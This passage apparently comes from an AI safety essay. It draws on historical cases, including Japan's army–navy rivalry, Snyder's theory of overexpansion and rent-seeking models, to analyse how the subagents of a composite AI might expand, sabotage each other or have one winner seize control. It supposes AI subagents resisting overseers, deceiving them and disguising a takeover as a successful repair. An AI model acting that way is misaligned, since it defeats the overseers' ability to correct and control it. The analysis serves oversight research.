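Historians and political scientists have long suspected leaders of starting wars to distract people from problems at home. Münster and Staal mention Argentina's 1982 seizure of the Falkland Islands as an example. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, examined that case and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus because the theory should have explained them easily, but he found surprisingly little support for it in either. He also describes the results of two decades of statistical tests as mixed and often contradictory.

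Such wars may not work. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, studied 46 military disputes and found that, on average, the disputes lowered public support for leaders. In the book *Diversionary War*, Oakes concludes that wars between states do little to control unrest at home.

This evidence counts against the claim that outside conflict reliably brings internal peace, but it applies only indirectly to subagents. Voters can blame a leader for a war without fighting each other any more than before. Human cohesion also has causes that subagents may lack. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011) mentions emotional bonds between group members and a willingness to sacrifice oneself for the group. Münster and Staal's argument requires neither, but it does require subagents to foresee how their joint decisions will affect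 their later infighting, and nobody has shown that an AI's subagents can do this.

### Expansion and sabotage at the same time

The two cases can happen at the same time. *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2024) models two equally large groups that can each choose to fight internally first, externally first, or both at once. A group that puts off the external conflict loses the prize, while one that puts off the internal conflict fights outsiders less hard because its members know they will have to fight over the winnings. Both groups therefore choose to fight internally and externally at once, although everyone would be better off if both groups put off the infighting.

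The political scientist Jack Snyder described a different route to the same combination in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He wanted to explain why some great powers kept expanding until they provoked an overwhelming alliance against themselves. In his account, each ruling faction wants a particular kind of expansion but none can impose its programme alone, so they trade support. The state then pursues several programmes at once and expands more than any one faction would have chosen.

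Suppose a country has three factions, two of which form the government. Each governing faction has a project that would bring it 5 but cost every faction, including itself, 2. Neither would accept the other's project alone, but if they trade support, each gains 5 − 4 = 1. The third faction loses 4, so the country loses 2 in total. If the two projects together also provoke a hostile alliance that costs each faction another 2, both governing factions lose as well.

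The factions should then give up the deal, but Snyder argues that they may not see the danger. To win support, they spread myths about how easy conquest is and how weak their enemies are, and some of their leaders come to believe these myths. In Germany before the First World War, landowners got grain tariffs that antagonised Russia, while the navy and heavy industry got a battle fleet that antagonised Britain. Snyder expects the worst overexpansion where a few concentrated interests share power. Democracies tend to do better because the voters who suffer from overexpansion have more say, while under a single ruler the outcome depends largely on that ruler.

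Japan is another of his main cases. From 1907, its army planned mainly for war with Russia and its navy for war with the United States. In 1936, the government adopted both the army's ambitions on the Asian mainland and the navy's in the south. That year it also restored a rule that only serving officers could be army or navy minister, so either service could bring down a government by withdrawing its minister, as the army did in 1940.

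By the autumn of 1941, many Japanese naval leaders doubted that they could win a long war against the United States. They were reluctant to admit this, partly because the army could then have claimed the navy's steel and money. The army refused to withdraw from China, though withdrawal might have allowed a settlement with the Americans. Each service blocked the retreat that would have hurt it most, and Japan attacked in December.

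The rivalry continued during the war. The army built its own submarines and aircraft carriers. In October 1944, the navy claimed to have sunk 11 American carriers off Taiwan, when it had sunk none. It soon doubted the claim but didn't warn the army. Expecting a weakened enemy, the army sent tens of thousands of soldiers to the Philippine island of Leyte, where most of them died.

Infighting therefore made Japan less likely to win, but it didn't prevent a war that killed millions of people. It also made the expansion harder to stop, because a retreat needed the consent of both the army and the navy. A composite AI whose subagents traded support in this way could similarly expand in several directions without a common plan. Overseers would probably notice such an AI sooner than one with a single careful plan, but no subagent could agree to stop on behalf of the others.

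Critics doubt that domestic bargaining explains as much as Snyder claims. In a 1992 review essay, Fareed Zakaria objected that Snyder assumes the international system rewards moderation, so he has to look for domestic causes whenever a state is aggressive. Ambitious states may simply be responding to opportunities and threats. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that by 1941 American pressure had left Japan with only bad choices, making war a desperate but not irrational gamble. Overexpansion is also hard to identify without hindsight, since the same policy might have looked prudent if it had succeeded.

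These objections weaken the claim that rivalry caused Japan's expansion, but not the evidence that the two services undermined each other while they expanded. Overseers therefore can't assume that an AI with obvious internal conflict is too divided to expand.

### When one subagent wins

Sabotage might also end because one subagent defeats the others. The composite AI would then act as a single coherent agent, as it would if its subagents merged, but the winner wouldn't have to respect the losers' goals.

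Dasgupta and Gupta show why such a winner could be more dangerous than the divided group. The table below applies their equations to a group of four facing a single opponent, which here represents united overseers.

| When the four settle their own contest | What they spend against the opponent, as a share of the prize | Their chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| After the external contest | 0.3% | 6% |
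| At the same time | 4% | 20% |
| Before the external contest | 25% | 50% |

A member that has already defeated its rivals keeps the whole prize if it beats the opponent, so it fights much harder. At the outset, all four members have better prospects if they settle their own contest first, even though three will lose it. But this works only if the opponent can't take the prize in the meantime. Between 1931 and 1937, the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek concentrated on fighting the Communists while Japan took more and more territory. He then agreed to a truce with the Communists so that both could fight Japan.

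If the same holds for an AI, overseers shouldn't wait for its subagents to finish fighting each other before intervening. In this model, subagents resist overseers least while they are still divided, which partly offsets the risk that pressure will unite them.

The model probably exaggerates the winner's advantage because it assumes that one member can fight as well as the whole group could. A subagent that crippled its rivals might lose abilities it needed. The losers might also survive in weakened form inside a trained network and regain influence after a later round of training.

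Overseers could easily mistake a takeover for a successful repair, as they could when they retrain the wrong subagent. The takeover would be good for the overseers if the winner shared their goals, but a contest decided by sabotage favours subagents that are good at deception and obstruction, which overseers wouldn't choose.
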